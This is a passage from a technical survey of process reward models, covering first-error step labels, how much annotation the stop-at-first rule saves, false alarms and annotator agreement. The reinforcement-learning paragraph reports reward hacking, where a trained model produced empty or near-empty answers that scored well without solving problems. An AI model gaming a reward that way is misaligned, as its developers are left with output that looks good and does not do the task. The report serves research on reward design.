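Jia and colleagues derived the whole-trace labels in the PRM800K experiment from the human first-error labels, so both kinds took the same labeling work. A developer who used answer checks instead would avoid that work but get noisier labels. Jia and colleagues simulated this noise by replacing some sound traces with flawed ones still labeled correct. At a noise rate of 15%, close to the one in six found in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, the score fell from 64.3 to 62.8, and at 20% it fell to 62.0.

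Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model (PRM) without any labels, using an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, to score the first errors the PRM proposes. They insert a plus sign after each step before the proposed error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measure the probability Qwen assigns to those signs. They score about 13 traces together, so that earlier traces serve as examples for later ones, and train the PRM to propose the positions with the highest combined probability. An added penalty keeps the PRM from proposing the first step, or no error, for nearly every trace.

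This PRM averaged 48.4 across the four parts of ProcessBench, compared with 37.2 for the same language model judging each trace separately. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may trail the best supervised PRMs on this benchmark. When they used it to choose among eight solutions, it scored 60.1, compared with 60.0 for an otherwise identical PRM trained on PRM800K's human labels.

That tie is weak evidence that human labels add nothing. All ten PRMs in the comparison scored between 60.0 and 60.8, whatever their training, while a perfect chooser would have reached 69.1, so the test can't show much about any of them. Human influence also shaped the traces, because Lightman and colleagues had selected most of them with an answer key and with PRMs trained on earlier human labels.

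In reinforcement learning, a PRM trained on human labels can be a worse reward than an unsupervised one. When the PRM's scores were the only reward, the version trained on human labels failed within 50 iterations on Qwen2.5-Math-7B because of reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds outputs that score well without solving the problem. On a related model, this led to empty or nearly empty answers. The unsupervised PRM lasted through training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and brought average accuracy to 54.3%, compared with 52.6% with outcome rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues don't yet know why it was more robust.

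**Combining a few human labels with many answers.** Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, model the reasoning after each step as either valid or containing an unresolved error. At step $t$ their PRM predicts a probability $b_t$ that the step breaks valid reasoning and a probability $c_t$ that it repairs an earlier error. The probability $v_t$ that the reasoning is valid is then

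$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-v_{t-1})\,c_t$$

Human labels supervise $v_t$ at the steps they cover. An outcome label directly supervises only the last value, but that value depends on every earlier step, so the label also provides a training signal for those steps. Gan and colleagues used 20% of PRM800K and three outcome-labeled traces for each human-labeled one.

They also trained the same design on each kind of label alone. The results cover locating errors on ProcessBench, choosing among finished solutions, guiding a search that keeps the four most promising partial solutions at each step, and providing rewards for reinforcement learning.

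| Labels | ProcessBench | Choosing solutions | Guiding search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 | 61.6 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.4 |

The value of error positions depends heavily on how they are used. Adding human labels to outcome labels improved results by 9.6 points for locating errors, 3.8 for reinforcement learning and 2.7 for search, but only 0.2 for choosing among finished solutions. That small gain helps explain the tie in Gadetsky and colleagues' best-of-8 test, where the task was also to choose among finished solutions.

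The first two rows are harder to compare with each other because the outcome-labeled set was larger. In reinforcement learning, only the version that combined both kinds of label beat ordinary GRPO with no PRM, which reached 63.0. A conventional PRM trained on the same 20% of human labels reached 59.0, slightly below the model's 59.2 before any reinforcement learning.

**Constructing traces with a known error.** Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, insert errors themselves so that they don't have to search for them. They generate a correct chain of formal logic and corrupt one step. They usually use a symbolic prover to confirm that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps, but for structural errors, such as a rule applied backwards, they check the structure instead. The prover then recomputes the later steps as though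 the corrupted one were true, and they translate the result into ordinary language.

On logic benchmarks, PRMs trained on these traces raised best-of-8 accuracy from 52.8% to 59.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 56.7% to 61.5% for Qwen-2.5-7B. Existing PRMs for mathematics achieved most of that gain, reaching 57.5% and 61.0%. The skill transferred poorly from logic to mathematics. With 20,000 synthetic examples, the Llama model scored 19.2 on ProcessBench, up from 4.1 but far below the other PRMs here. Exact error positions are evidently not enough if the errors don't resemble those that models make in practice.

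### Labels on steps after the first error

Models now supply most of the first-error positions used in training, and they sometimes get them wrong. Chi and Wang tested this on 100 of their synthetic traces, each with 7 to 10 steps. Gemini 3.1 judged 94.1% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 82.5% of traces. For GPT-5, the figures were 86.6% and 57.5%. Chi and Wang conclude that locating the first error is a different skill from judging steps, but accumulated mistakes could also explain the gap. Finding an error at step 5 takes five correct verdicts in a row, which would happen 74% of the time at 94.1% accuracy per step if mistakes were independent. Either way, a grader that judges nearly every step correctly can still misplace the first error in one trace out of six, and longer traces give it more chances to do so.

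More accurate first-error positions would not show whether the steps after the error are worth labeling. ProcessBench can't show this either, because it scores only the location of the first error. A PRM that flags step 12 of the 40-step trace and rejects everything after it gets the same full marks as one that flags step 12, identifies the repair at step 20 and catches the new error at step 33.

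Steps after the first error may also matter. When Gan and colleagues fixed the repair probability at zero, so that an error could never be undone, their PRM lost 3.3 points in guiding search and 2.2 in reinforcement learning, but only 1.3 on ProcessBench. PRM800K has no labels after the first error, so the PRM had to learn about repairs almost entirely from final answers. Public datasets contained few human-labeled examples of repairs, so Gan and colleagues had Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of steps to check what the PRM had learned.

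None of the experiments described here compares a PRM trained on first-error labels with one trained on full labels of the same traces. PRM800K can't support that comparison without new annotation. The comparison would require traces with human labels on every step, one PRM trained on all the labels, another trained only on the labels up to the first error, and a test that scores both PRMs on the steps after that error.

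## Stopping at the first mistake

A first-error label limits what the dataset stores, but the annotator may still read the whole trace. A stop-at-first rule also limits how much the annotator reads, and reading takes most of the time.

Several projects that use first-error labels save no reading. The physicists who labeled traces for *The Answer Is Not the Argument* recorded one step number per trace, but the paper says finding it takes "a close reading of the whole trace". In Potato's default mode, one click labels every step, but annotators can read to the end before they click. The experts who labeled the Who&When agent logs for Zhang and colleagues had to read past a mistake to judge whether correcting it would have made the run succeed.

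### PRM800K and BIG-Bench Mistake

Lightman and colleagues adopted the stop-at-first rule partway through collecting PRM800K. In phase 1, the model proposed several candidates for each next step, and the labeler rated them all. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive candidate, or from a neutral one if there were no positives. If every candidate was negative, the labeler could write a step instead, so a mistake never ended the task. Many candidates repeated each other, and some solutions had long runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made very slow progress. They found that labelers "spent a lot of time supervising long uninteresting solutions", and ended phase 1 after about 40,000 labels.

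In phase 2, the model wrote complete solutions in advance and the task ended at the first negative step. The researchers also began choosing convincing wrong solutions, so the share that ended correctly fell from 85.1% to 13.2%. Yet the share of correct steps rose from 58.6% to 74.1%. The stop-at-first rule probably explains part of this rise, because a failed solution now contributed the sound steps before its first error but none of the steps after it. PRM800K can't show how much time the rule saved, because Lightman and colleagues don't report labeling times for the two phases and changed the format, the stopping point and the choice of solutions together.

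Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) used the same rule in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* for BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five simple tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, at least three people labeled each trace. They judged the steps in order and could submit once they had marked one step wrong or judged them all.

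Tyen (2024) explains in *Our Annotations Guide for BIG-Bench Mistake* that the interface enforced this rule by deactivating the buttons for later steps after a negative label. The annotators also saw the target answer, with a warning that a trace with the right answer may still contain errors. Clicking a word highlighted it throughout the trace, so annotators could apparently still read the later steps. Blocking only the labels fits the reason Tyen and colleagues give for the rule, which is to avoid having to label sound deductions from an earlier mistake. Stopping early would have saved little reading anyway, because the traces in these four tasks averaged only 5 to 12 steps.

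### How much reading the rule saves

Suppose each step has the same chance $h$ of containing an error, whatever came before it, and the annotator makes no mistakes. The annotator reaches step $t$ only if the $t-1$ steps before it are all correct, which has probability $(1-h)^{t-1}$. Adding these probabilities over a trace of $T$ steps gives the expected number of steps read:

$$E[N]=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-h)^{t-1}=\frac{1-(1-h)^T}{h}$$

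The table applies this formula to three lengths. The longest, 469 steps, is the average that *TRACES* reported for one open model on contest problems.

| Error rate per step | 40 steps | 200 steps | 469 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 28 (69%) | 49 (25%) | 50 (11%) |
| 0.5% | 36 (91%) | 127 (63%) | 181 (39%) |
| 0.2% | 38 (96%) | 165 (82%) | 304 (65%) |

On average, an annotator reads at most $1/h$ steps, or 50 steps at a 2% error rate, however long the trace is. The saving shrinks as models improve. It depends roughly on the product $hT$, the expected number of errors in a full trace. If a new model makes a fifth as many errors per step but writes five times as many steps, the annotator still reads about 69% of each trace.

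The stop-at-first rule saves nothing on correct traces, which can account for most of the reading. At an error rate of 0.2% per step, two-thirds of 200-step traces contain no error. In the other third, the first error comes at step 94 on average. The rule is much more effective when traces are selected for wrong answers, as Lightman and colleagues did in phase 2. In the 40-step example, the annotator stops at step 12 and reads 30% of the trace.

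### Whether the error rate is constant

A constant error rate is a common simplification. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, uses it to explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. If a task consists of many subtasks, each with the same independent chance of failure, the success rate falls exponentially as the task gets longer.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that such success curves can't show how the error rate changes within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. For five frontier models in one data release, they are evidence against an average failure rate that stays constant or falls during a task. This result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm, and in a later release it also depends on how the researchers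 obtained the human completion times.

The mix of easy and hard problems also affects annotation budgets. Suppose half of a set of 200-step traces have no errors and the other half have a 4% error rate per step. An annotator who stops at the first error reads all 200 steps of each error-free trace and about 25 steps of each of the others, an average of about 112. With the average error rate of 2%, the formula gives only 49. Any variation in error rates between traces makes the true average higher than the formula's estimate, so a pilot on real traces is a safer basis for a budget than an average error rate.

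The rate also changes with position. In the olympiad solutions that Pandit and colleagues labeled, models tended to start correctly and go wrong after a few steps. *ProJudge* (2025), a benchmark of solutions in several scientific subjects, reports that first errors peak earlier, around steps 0 to 3, although reasoning errors become more frequent later. Stopping at the first error saves more reading when that error comes early, so the saving on one kind of material may not carry over to another.

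*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tests the constant-rate model on agent tasks and concludes that success falls faster than that model predicts. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on only 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell less than predicted, from 76.3% to 50.5%, where the same calculation gives about 34%. The paper treats rising early-failure rates as a sign that errors at different steps are correlated. But if one error is enough to fail a task, the further errors it causes can't lower the success rate. They matter a great deal for the steps after the first error, which an annotator who stops there never sees.

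### How much signal the annotator gives up

If step errors are independent, stopping loses signal only in proportion to the reading it saves. Before judging a step, the annotator's uncertainty about it, in bits, is

$$H(h)=-h\log_2 h-(1-h)\log_2(1-h)$$

At a 2% error rate, the uncertainty about each step's label, $H(h)$, is 0.14 bits. Full labeling resolves this uncertainty for all $T$ steps, for a total of $T \cdot H(h)$. An annotator who stops at the first mistake resolves it only for the steps reached, for an expected total of $E[N] \cdot H(h)$. On a 40-step trace, full labeling yields 5.7 bits from 40 steps, while stopping at the first mistake yields 3.9 bits from 28 steps on average. Both methods yield 0.14 bits per step read.

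The annotator can spend the saved time on other traces. A budget of 1,000 steps covers 25 complete 40-step traces, or about 36 if the annotator stops at the first mistake, and yields about 141 bits either way. A developer who wants a PRM to work on many kinds of problem will often benefit more from the variety of extra traces than from complete labels on fewer traces.

This equality ignores the time an annotator needs to understand each new problem. If that takes as long as reading ten steps, stopping at the first mistake gives about 13% less information per unit of time than full labeling on 200-step traces with a 2% error rate per step. The gap could be larger for olympiad problems with long reference solutions.

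Independence fails in several ways. For example, under the strict rule for steps that build on an error, the labels for steps 13 to 19 are largely predictable once an annotator has found the double count at step 12. Reading those steps adds little information, which favors stopping.

New errors that cluster after the first one have the opposite effect. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a dictionary that assigns a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100,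 even though the score for each turn ignored mistakes carried over from earlier ones.

If the error rate rises from 2% to 10% after the first mistake, each later step carries 0.47 bits, more than three times as much as an earlier step, so an annotator who stops at the mistake misses the most informative part of the trace. Sinha and colleagues found that models that think before answering are not affected by their earlier mistakes. This result is encouraging for reasoning traces, but the experiment tested errors in previous answers, not in the middle of the model's own thinking.

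Stopping also changes which steps get labels. If each step has a 2% chance of error, an annotator reaches step 150 in 5% of 200-step traces, and in all of those the first 149 steps are correct. A PRM trained on these labels would learn about late steps almost entirely from traces with no earlier mistakes.

### False alarms

So far the annotator has made no mistakes. Now suppose they mark a correct step as wrong with probability $a$, independently at each step. A correct trace of $T$ steps survives only if they make no false alarm at any of them:

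$$P(\text{correct trace failed})=1-(1-a)^T$$

If an annotator wrongly flags 1% of correct steps ($a = 1\%$), they will wrongly fail 9% of correct nine-step solutions, 33% of correct 40-step traces and 63% of correct 100-step traces. To wrongly fail only 5% of the 100-step traces, they could flag only about one in 2,000 correct steps, which is a demanding standard for someone checking algebra for hours.

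Full labeling has the same problem if one negative label is enough to fail the whole trace. But a full labeler who makes one false alarm in 100 steps still supplies 99 correct labels, while a labeler who stops at a false alarm at step 20 leaves the remaining 80 steps unlabeled.

False alarms also become a larger share of the recorded errors as models improve. If the annotator never misses a real error, the share of stops that are false alarms is

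$$\frac{a(1-h)}{h+a(1-h)}$$

With a 1% false alarm rate and a 2% error rate, a third of the recorded first errors are false, and this rises to 83% if the error rate drops to 0.2%. A PRM trained on those labels would mostly learn what annotators find suspicious.

The false alarms would also make the rule look more efficient than it is if a project measured only annotation time. At an error rate of 0.2%, an annotator who makes no mistakes reads an average of 165 steps of a 200-step trace. With 1% false alarms, the average falls to 76.

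Real false-alarm rates vary with the annotator and the material, and an annotator's mistakes aren't independent, since one difficult passage may cause several. If most false alarms occur in a few traces, fewer correct traces fail than the formula predicts. Even so, a false-alarm rate that hardly matters for nine-step solutions can make labels unreliable for traces with hundreds of steps.

### Evidence from model graders

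Most of the direct evidence on stepwise judging comes from language models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, eight models graded physics traces without seeing the reference answer, both by reading the whole trace and by judging one step at a time with the later steps hidden. When judging stepwise, the first step a model flagged counted as its first-error label. Balanced accuracy, in the table, is the average of the share of flawed traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed.

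| | Whole trace | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Flawed traces where the grader named the right step | 26.1% | 19.6% |
| Flawed traces missed | 38.3% | 42.2% |

The paper's averages suggest that the stepwise graders scored lower mainly because they missed or misplaced errors, not because they raised more false alarms. The paper warns that false alarms accumulate with length when a grader decides at every step, but its averages imply that the models passed about 65% of sound traces whether they judged step by step or read whole traces. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the weakest grader, wrongly flagged about 82% of sound traces when it judged step by step and 92% when it read whole traces.

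These traces were short, though, with a median of 10 to 12.5 steps for the flawed ones. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, passed 96.7% of sound traces when grading step by step. If that rate came from ten independent decisions per trace, the same model would wrongly fail about 29% of sound 100-step traces. The experiment also changed several things at once, since the stepwise graders lacked later context, saw the text in pieces and made many more decisions. The paper therefore doesn't present the gap as a precise estimate of how much worse grading gets without the later steps.

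Tyen and colleagues found a clearer effect with older models. Accuracy on mistake-free traces fell considerably when the models judged each step separately, and fell further when they wrote out their reasoning about each step. The researchers suggest that every extra call is another chance to report a mistake. Yet GPT-4's overall accuracy rose from 39.8% when it judged whole traces to 52.9% when it gave a separate yes-or-no verdict on each step, because most traces in the dataset contain a mistake. On a set of mostly correct traces, judging whole traces could be more accurate.

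Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read agent logs one step at a time and stop at the first mistake, as a human annotator would under the rule. On logs of up to ten steps, with the correct answer to the task available, it identified the decisive step in 25.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% when it read the whole log at once. But it identified the responsible agent in only 35.2% of cases, compared with 54.3% for whole-log reading. On a set of longer logs, stepwise reading was slightly better at finding the exact step, but whole-log reading more often came within five steps of it (43.1% against 33.6%). All the logs came from failed runs, so the test did not measure false alarms on successful ones.

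The stepwise judge also used 87,720 tokens per long log, five times as many as the judge that read everything at once. A model called separately for each step has to process the earlier steps again every time. People remember some of what they have read, so the stop-at-first rule can save human labor even when the equivalent procedure uses more tokens with a model.

### Errors visible only in hindsight

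Some mistakes look sound until a later step exposes them. For example, a definition may leave out a case that matters only 30 steps later. Uesato and colleagues also counted a true step as a mistake if it led to a dead end, and an annotator may not recognize such a step until the solution gets stuck.

The stop-at-first rule makes false alarms harder to correct than missed errors. An annotator who misses an error keeps reading and may still discover it. In the example, someone who overlooks the double count at step 12 reaches step 20, which identifies it, and can go back and mark step 12 if the interface allows it. After a false alarm, the task closes before the annotator sees any later explanation. If step 8 uses a formula whose justification comes in step 10, an annotator who rejects step 8 never reads the justification.

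*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) gives indirect evidence that later text helps in judging earlier steps. Its PRM scores the steps both in their normal order and in reverse, starting from the conclusion. Reverse scoring worked better for early steps and forward scoring for late ones. People may not show the same pattern, but an annotator who stops early judges the early steps as the forward scorer does, without seeing the later ones.

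### A second look before the task closes

The simplest remedy is to show the annotator a few more steps after a negative label and ask them to confirm it. In the example, a five-step look-ahead means the annotator reads 17 steps instead of 12. An eight-step look-ahead reaches the model's correction at step 20, so the annotator reads half the trace but gets strong confirmation that step 12 was wrong. On a correct trace, the look-ahead adds little reading because an annotator who withdraws a false alarm would have read those steps next anyway. If the look-ahead removed 80% of false alarms, an initial rate of 1% per step would fall to 0.2%, and the share of correct 100-step traces wrongly marked as incorrect would fall from 63% to 18%.

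Revealing the correct answer at this point is riskier. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, graders also reviewed their whole-trace verdicts, either after seeing the correct answer or after only being invited to reconsider. Seeing the answer increased how often they withdrew flags on sound traces by 41 percentage points. But it also increased how often they withdrew correct flags on traces with a right answer and faulty reasoning, by 19 points. A project that wants to catch faulty reasoning behind right answers should ask graders to look again without showing them the answer.

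Adding annotators is another option, but its effect depends on how the project combines their verdicts. Suppose three people independently grade a correct 100-step trace, each wrongly flagging 1% of correct steps. Each person has a 63% chance of failing the trace, and a majority vote on whether it contains an error has a 70% chance, which is worse than using one annotator. Asking a second person to confirm each flagged step before the task closes works much better. If the two annotators' mistakes are independent, both reject a given correct step once in 10,000 times, and about 1% of correct traces fail. A confusing step may mislead both, so the real benefit would be smaller.

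*E-valuator* (2025) describes a statistical test for model graders that controls the false-alarm rate over a whole agent run. After each step, the test combines the grader's scores so far into one number and raises an alarm if that number crosses a threshold. The user chooses an acceptable rate, say 5%, and the threshold keeps the chance of any alarm on a successful run below that rate. The test predicts whether the final output will be correct, so it would need adapting to locate the first error.

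All of these remedies depend on knowing the false-alarm rate, which can't be estimated from stop-at-first labels alone. A project can estimate it by having a different annotator read a random tenth of the traces to the end. For 200-step traces with a 2% error rate, this adds an average of 20 steps of reading per trace to the original 49. The complete readings would also show what kinds of error occur after the stopping point.

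## How well annotators agree on where the first error is

A second annotator can check a first-error label only if careful readers tend to choose the same step. In the pilot study for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, annotators usually didn't choose the same step. The lead author labeled nine physics traces as worked examples and recorded a training video, and six annotators then independently labeled 18 more traces. The table gives their pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of annotators who gave the same answer about a trace.

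| Question | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the final answer correct? | 93.0% |
| Does the reasoning contain an error? | 85.9% |
| Which step contains the first error? | 43.4% |
| Which step, counting neighboring steps as agreement? | 64.3% |

Eighteen traces is a small sample, but the main study found a similar pattern. Physicists labeled 174 of its 237 traces, and two language models separately labeled all 237 by debating each one. On the traces both had labeled, the physicists and the models agreed about the final answer 95.6% of the time and about whether there was an error 79.3% of the time. When both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with the 15.1% expected from choosing steps at random.

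Annotators disagree partly because a first error can have more than one defensible location. Suppose a solution misstates a height in step 2 and makes a separate mistake in step 7 that causes the wrong answer. Annotators could reasonably pick either, so the rules had to specify the earliest false statement, which here is step 2. In the pilot, annotators disagreed most over how to treat an approach that the model tries and then drops, which the next section covers.

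In the pilot, annotators also rated each trace's coherence and named the type of error. They gave the same coherence rating in 92.2% of judgments, and two error types accounted for 74.5% of the answers. The researchers dropped both questions. When nearly all ratings are the same, agreement is high but the ratings do little to distinguish one trace from another.

### Correcting for chance

Annotators also agree by luck more often when there are fewer answers to choose from. Cohen's kappa corrects for this when there are two annotators:

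$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random, but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to three or more annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also works with missing labels, and it can count labels that are close together as a smaller disagreement than labels that are far apart.

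The correction for chance agreement can be large. Uesato and colleagues had two people judge whether solutions with a correct final answer were free of errors. The raters agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.34. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 80%, which is what two raters would reach if each flagged 11% of solutions at random.

The same correction can be roughly estimated for the main physics study. If the physicists and the models used each label about as often as it appears in the final dataset, kappa is about 0.90 for the final answer and 0.58 for whether there is an error. For the exact step, the 15.1% chance rate gives a kappa of 0.43. Agreement on the exact step is still the lowest of the three, but the gap between it and agreement on whether there is an error is smaller than in the raw percentages.

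### Agreement on short tasks and on mathematics

Tyen and colleagues report Krippendorff's alphas between 0.979 and 0.998 for the four tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake that people labeled. Their annotators had no special expertise, but the researchers had chosen tasks where mistakes would be unambiguous, such as a word missing from a sorted list. These figures show that people can locate obvious first errors almost perfectly, but not how well they would do on a long derivation.

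*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows more clearly how agreement changes with difficulty. The annotators had doctoral-level mathematical expertise and had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. They still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three people labeled each solution, and if they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label. The table shows how often the first three all agreed.

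| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Agreement among three people is a stricter test than pairwise agreement, so the 47.8% isn't comparable with the physics pilot's 43.4%. The table also leaves out the hardest cases. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of all solutions, nearly all because no three of the five annotators agreed. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions that remained, or about 46% of all the solutions they labeled.

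Discarding disputed solutions makes a benchmark's labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the benchmark easier. In the physics study, the model graders named the right step 26.1% of the time across all flawed traces, and 38.2% of the time on the 19 traces where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the step.

### Agreement on agent logs

Annotators of agent logs usually look for the step that caused the failure, which may not be the first false statement. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) started from the failing test and worked backward to the earliest decision that led to the failure. Two people labeled a random 15% of the runs, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.73. *TrajAudit* (2026) reports 0.78 for a similar label on coding runs.

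In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people label each run. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 on tool-use tasks such as changing an airline booking, where runs averaged 29 steps, and 0.67 on coding tasks, where runs averaged 120 steps. Length may explain some of the difference, but the type of task also differed.

These kappas are higher than the 0.43 from physics, even though many of the logs are longer. But the annotators had more help, so the higher kappas don't show that causes are easier to locate than false statements. The annotators knew the run had failed. Li and colleagues also had the reference solution and could run the code. Qi and colleagues' annotators saw which requirements or tests had failed, along with the steps three language models had proposed. Such proposals can pull annotators toward the same answer, a problem discussed under spot checks.

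The 0.67 also covers only 86 of the 110 coding runs that people labeled. Qi and colleagues dropped the other 24 because all three annotators had chosen different steps. Pairwise agreement was 66.7% on the runs they kept, so across all 110 it was about 52%.

Outcome labels for agents aren't always reliable either. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two people judged whether agents had fully completed computer tasks, and kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across three agents. This range overlaps with the kappas for locating the cause of a failure, so the best evidence that location is the harder judgment comes from studies like the physics pilot, where the same people answered both questions about the same traces.

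### Agreement and accuracy

Annotators can agree and still be wrong about the cause. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) compares labels with changes in the agent's own probability of success during a run. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same label to 15 of 30 failed runs. Of ten successful runs mixed in as decoys, the human flagged only one and Claude flagged none. But only two of the 23 steps the human named fell in the interval where the run was decisively lost, and ten came after the point of no return.

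In *TrajAudit*, annotators replaced the labeled step in 30 runs with a corrected one and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded. Correcting that step was therefore enough, but correcting an earlier step might also have worked, and some runs might have succeeded if retried without any correction.

Neither test applies directly to labels for the first false statement, because that statement may hardly change the chance of success if the model later corrects it.

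### Screening annotators

The simplest way to improve agreement is to choose annotators carefully. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on four solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on the first major mistake. Candidates had to get at least three right, and 21 joined the project. For 20% of the training problems, two people labeled each solution, and the researchers removed all the work of four annotators who agreed with others less than 75% of the time.

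On the remaining data, agreement on the first wrong step was 92%, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly too high because the researchers used the same duplicate labels to remove weak annotators and to measure agreement. Agreement was lower on solutions with correct answers, where kappa was 0.34. The researchers suggest this is because wrong answers often follow from a fairly clear mistake.

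They removed 21% of their training labels. They also had a fifth of the problems labeled twice, so they paid for about 1.5 readings per solution they kept, not counting the screening.

Lightman and colleagues checked labelers with gold questions, which the researchers had already labeled. For PRM800K's main phase, each labeler first answered 30 gold questions and had to match the researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers then mixed 10 to 20 more into each of ten rounds of labeling and removed labelers whose work declined too much. They also used the results to write training material on common mistakes.

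A longer test screens annotators much better. Someone who finds the right step 60% of the time has a 48% chance of getting at least three out of four right, but only a 4% chance of getting at least 23 out of 30. But gold questions need answers that the researchers are sure of, so they mostly test performance on clear errors.

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels for PRM800K but trained on only about 800,000. The remaining quarter came from quality-control questions and tasks that labelers couldn't complete.

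### Votes and adjudication

Good annotators can still disagree after screening, and studies resolve these cases differently. Tyen and colleagues took the majority label. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels for Who&When, so they voted on one another's uncertain cases and discussed any they still disagreed on.

In the physics study, the lead author resolved disagreements without seeing whether a label came from the physicists or the models. He set the label himself for 42 of the 237 traces, including 16 of the 24 with a correct answer but faulty reasoning. The labels for those 24 traces, the group of most interest, therefore depend heavily on one person's judgment.

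Repeat labeling can use up most of the effort that a first-error design saves. The table shows this for the 40-step example, where one pass that stops at step 12 takes 30% of the reading needed for full labeling. The table counts only reading and assumes that two annotators disagree half the time, roughly as in the main physics study.

| Procedure | Cost relative to one full labeling |
|---|---|
| One pass | 30% |
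| One pass, with a fifth of traces labeled twice | 36% |
| Two passes, and a third if they disagree | 75% |
| Three passes | 90% |
| Two passes, and an adjudicator who reads the whole trace if they disagree | 110% |

Zheng and colleagues' procedure takes even more work. If every discarded solution took five annotators, they needed about 5.6 readings for each label they kept. At 30% of the work of a full labeling per reading, that is equivalent to nearly 1.7 full labelings.

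Three passes don't guarantee a usable label either. Suppose each annotator finds the right step with probability $p$, and wrong choices never coincide. Two annotators then agree with probability $p^2$, so the pilot's 43.4% implies $p \approx 0.66$. The chance that at least two of three annotators agree is

$$3p^2-2p^3\approx 0.73$$

About 27% of traces would have no majority, close to the 22% (24 of 110) of coding runs that Qi and colleagues dropped. In practice, annotators sometimes make the same wrong choice, so more traces have a majority, but some of those majorities will be wrong.

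The comparison with full labeling is fair only if one full pass is reliable enough. Qi and colleagues also had three people judge every step of 50 failed runs, and Fleiss' kappa for whether a step was wrong was only 0.54. Three full passes would cost 300% of one, so if both methods need the same number of passes, first-error labeling still costs 30% as much as full labeling.

However, small disagreements affect full labels less than first-error labels. Suppose one annotator marks step 12 of the example and another marks step 13, where the model first uses the inflated total. Their first-error labels don't match. If both had judged every step and differed only on step 12, they would have agreed on 39 of the 40 steps.

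### Accepting neighboring steps

Counting neighboring steps as a match raised agreement in the physics pilot from 43.4% to 64.3%, but it also makes chance matches more common. If two annotators each pick a step at random from a trace of $T$ steps, they match exactly with probability $1/T$ and come within one step with probability $(3T-2)/T^2$. These probabilities are 10% and 28% for a 10-step trace, and 2.5% and 7.4% for a 40-step trace, so counting neighboring steps adds fewer chance matches on long traces.

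In the physics study, accepting neighboring steps raised the model graders' success rate by 11.1 percentage points, but it raised the rate expected from random placement by 13.6, so the graders' improvement was no more than chance would produce. The human annotators' near misses look more meaningful, because about 37% of the pairs that disagreed were one step apart, compared with the 20% expected from random choices on a ten-step trace.

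*SearchAuditor* uses a more flexible tolerance. Annotators marked the critical step and the smallest continuous span in which every decision step would be an acceptable answer. The span can be a single step for a clear error and longer for an ambiguous one. The best automatic method found the exact step in 44.9% of runs and a step within the span in 58.7%. However, only one person labeled each run, so the spans show what that annotator considered acceptable and don't measure how far several annotators would have differed.

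Tolerance is easy to apply when scoring a grader, but training a PRM requires a target for each step included in the loss. If one annotator places the first error at step 12 and another at step 13, a developer using prefix labels can leave only step 12 out of the loss, because both agree that the trace is sound through step 11 and contains an error by step 13.

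## Traces that correct themselves after an error

Even if every annotator chose step 12 in the 40-step example, that label would omit the repair of the double count, 12 more sound steps and the multiplication error that makes the answer wrong, all in steps 20 to 40. The same label would fit a trace that never fixed the double count, or one that fixed it and finished correctly. The outcome label rules out the second, but someone who knows only that the first error is at step 12 and the answer is wrong will probably blame the double count, which had no effect on the answer.

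First-error labels suit short solutions better than long traces. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out that models writing short solutions didn't reflect on their own work, so the steps after a mistake were likely to be wrong too. The position of the first error was therefore enough to label most of the steps. Newer models test ideas, notice mistakes and recover, but recent PRM methods such as that of Gadetsky and colleagues still use first-error labels.

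### How often an error reaches the answer

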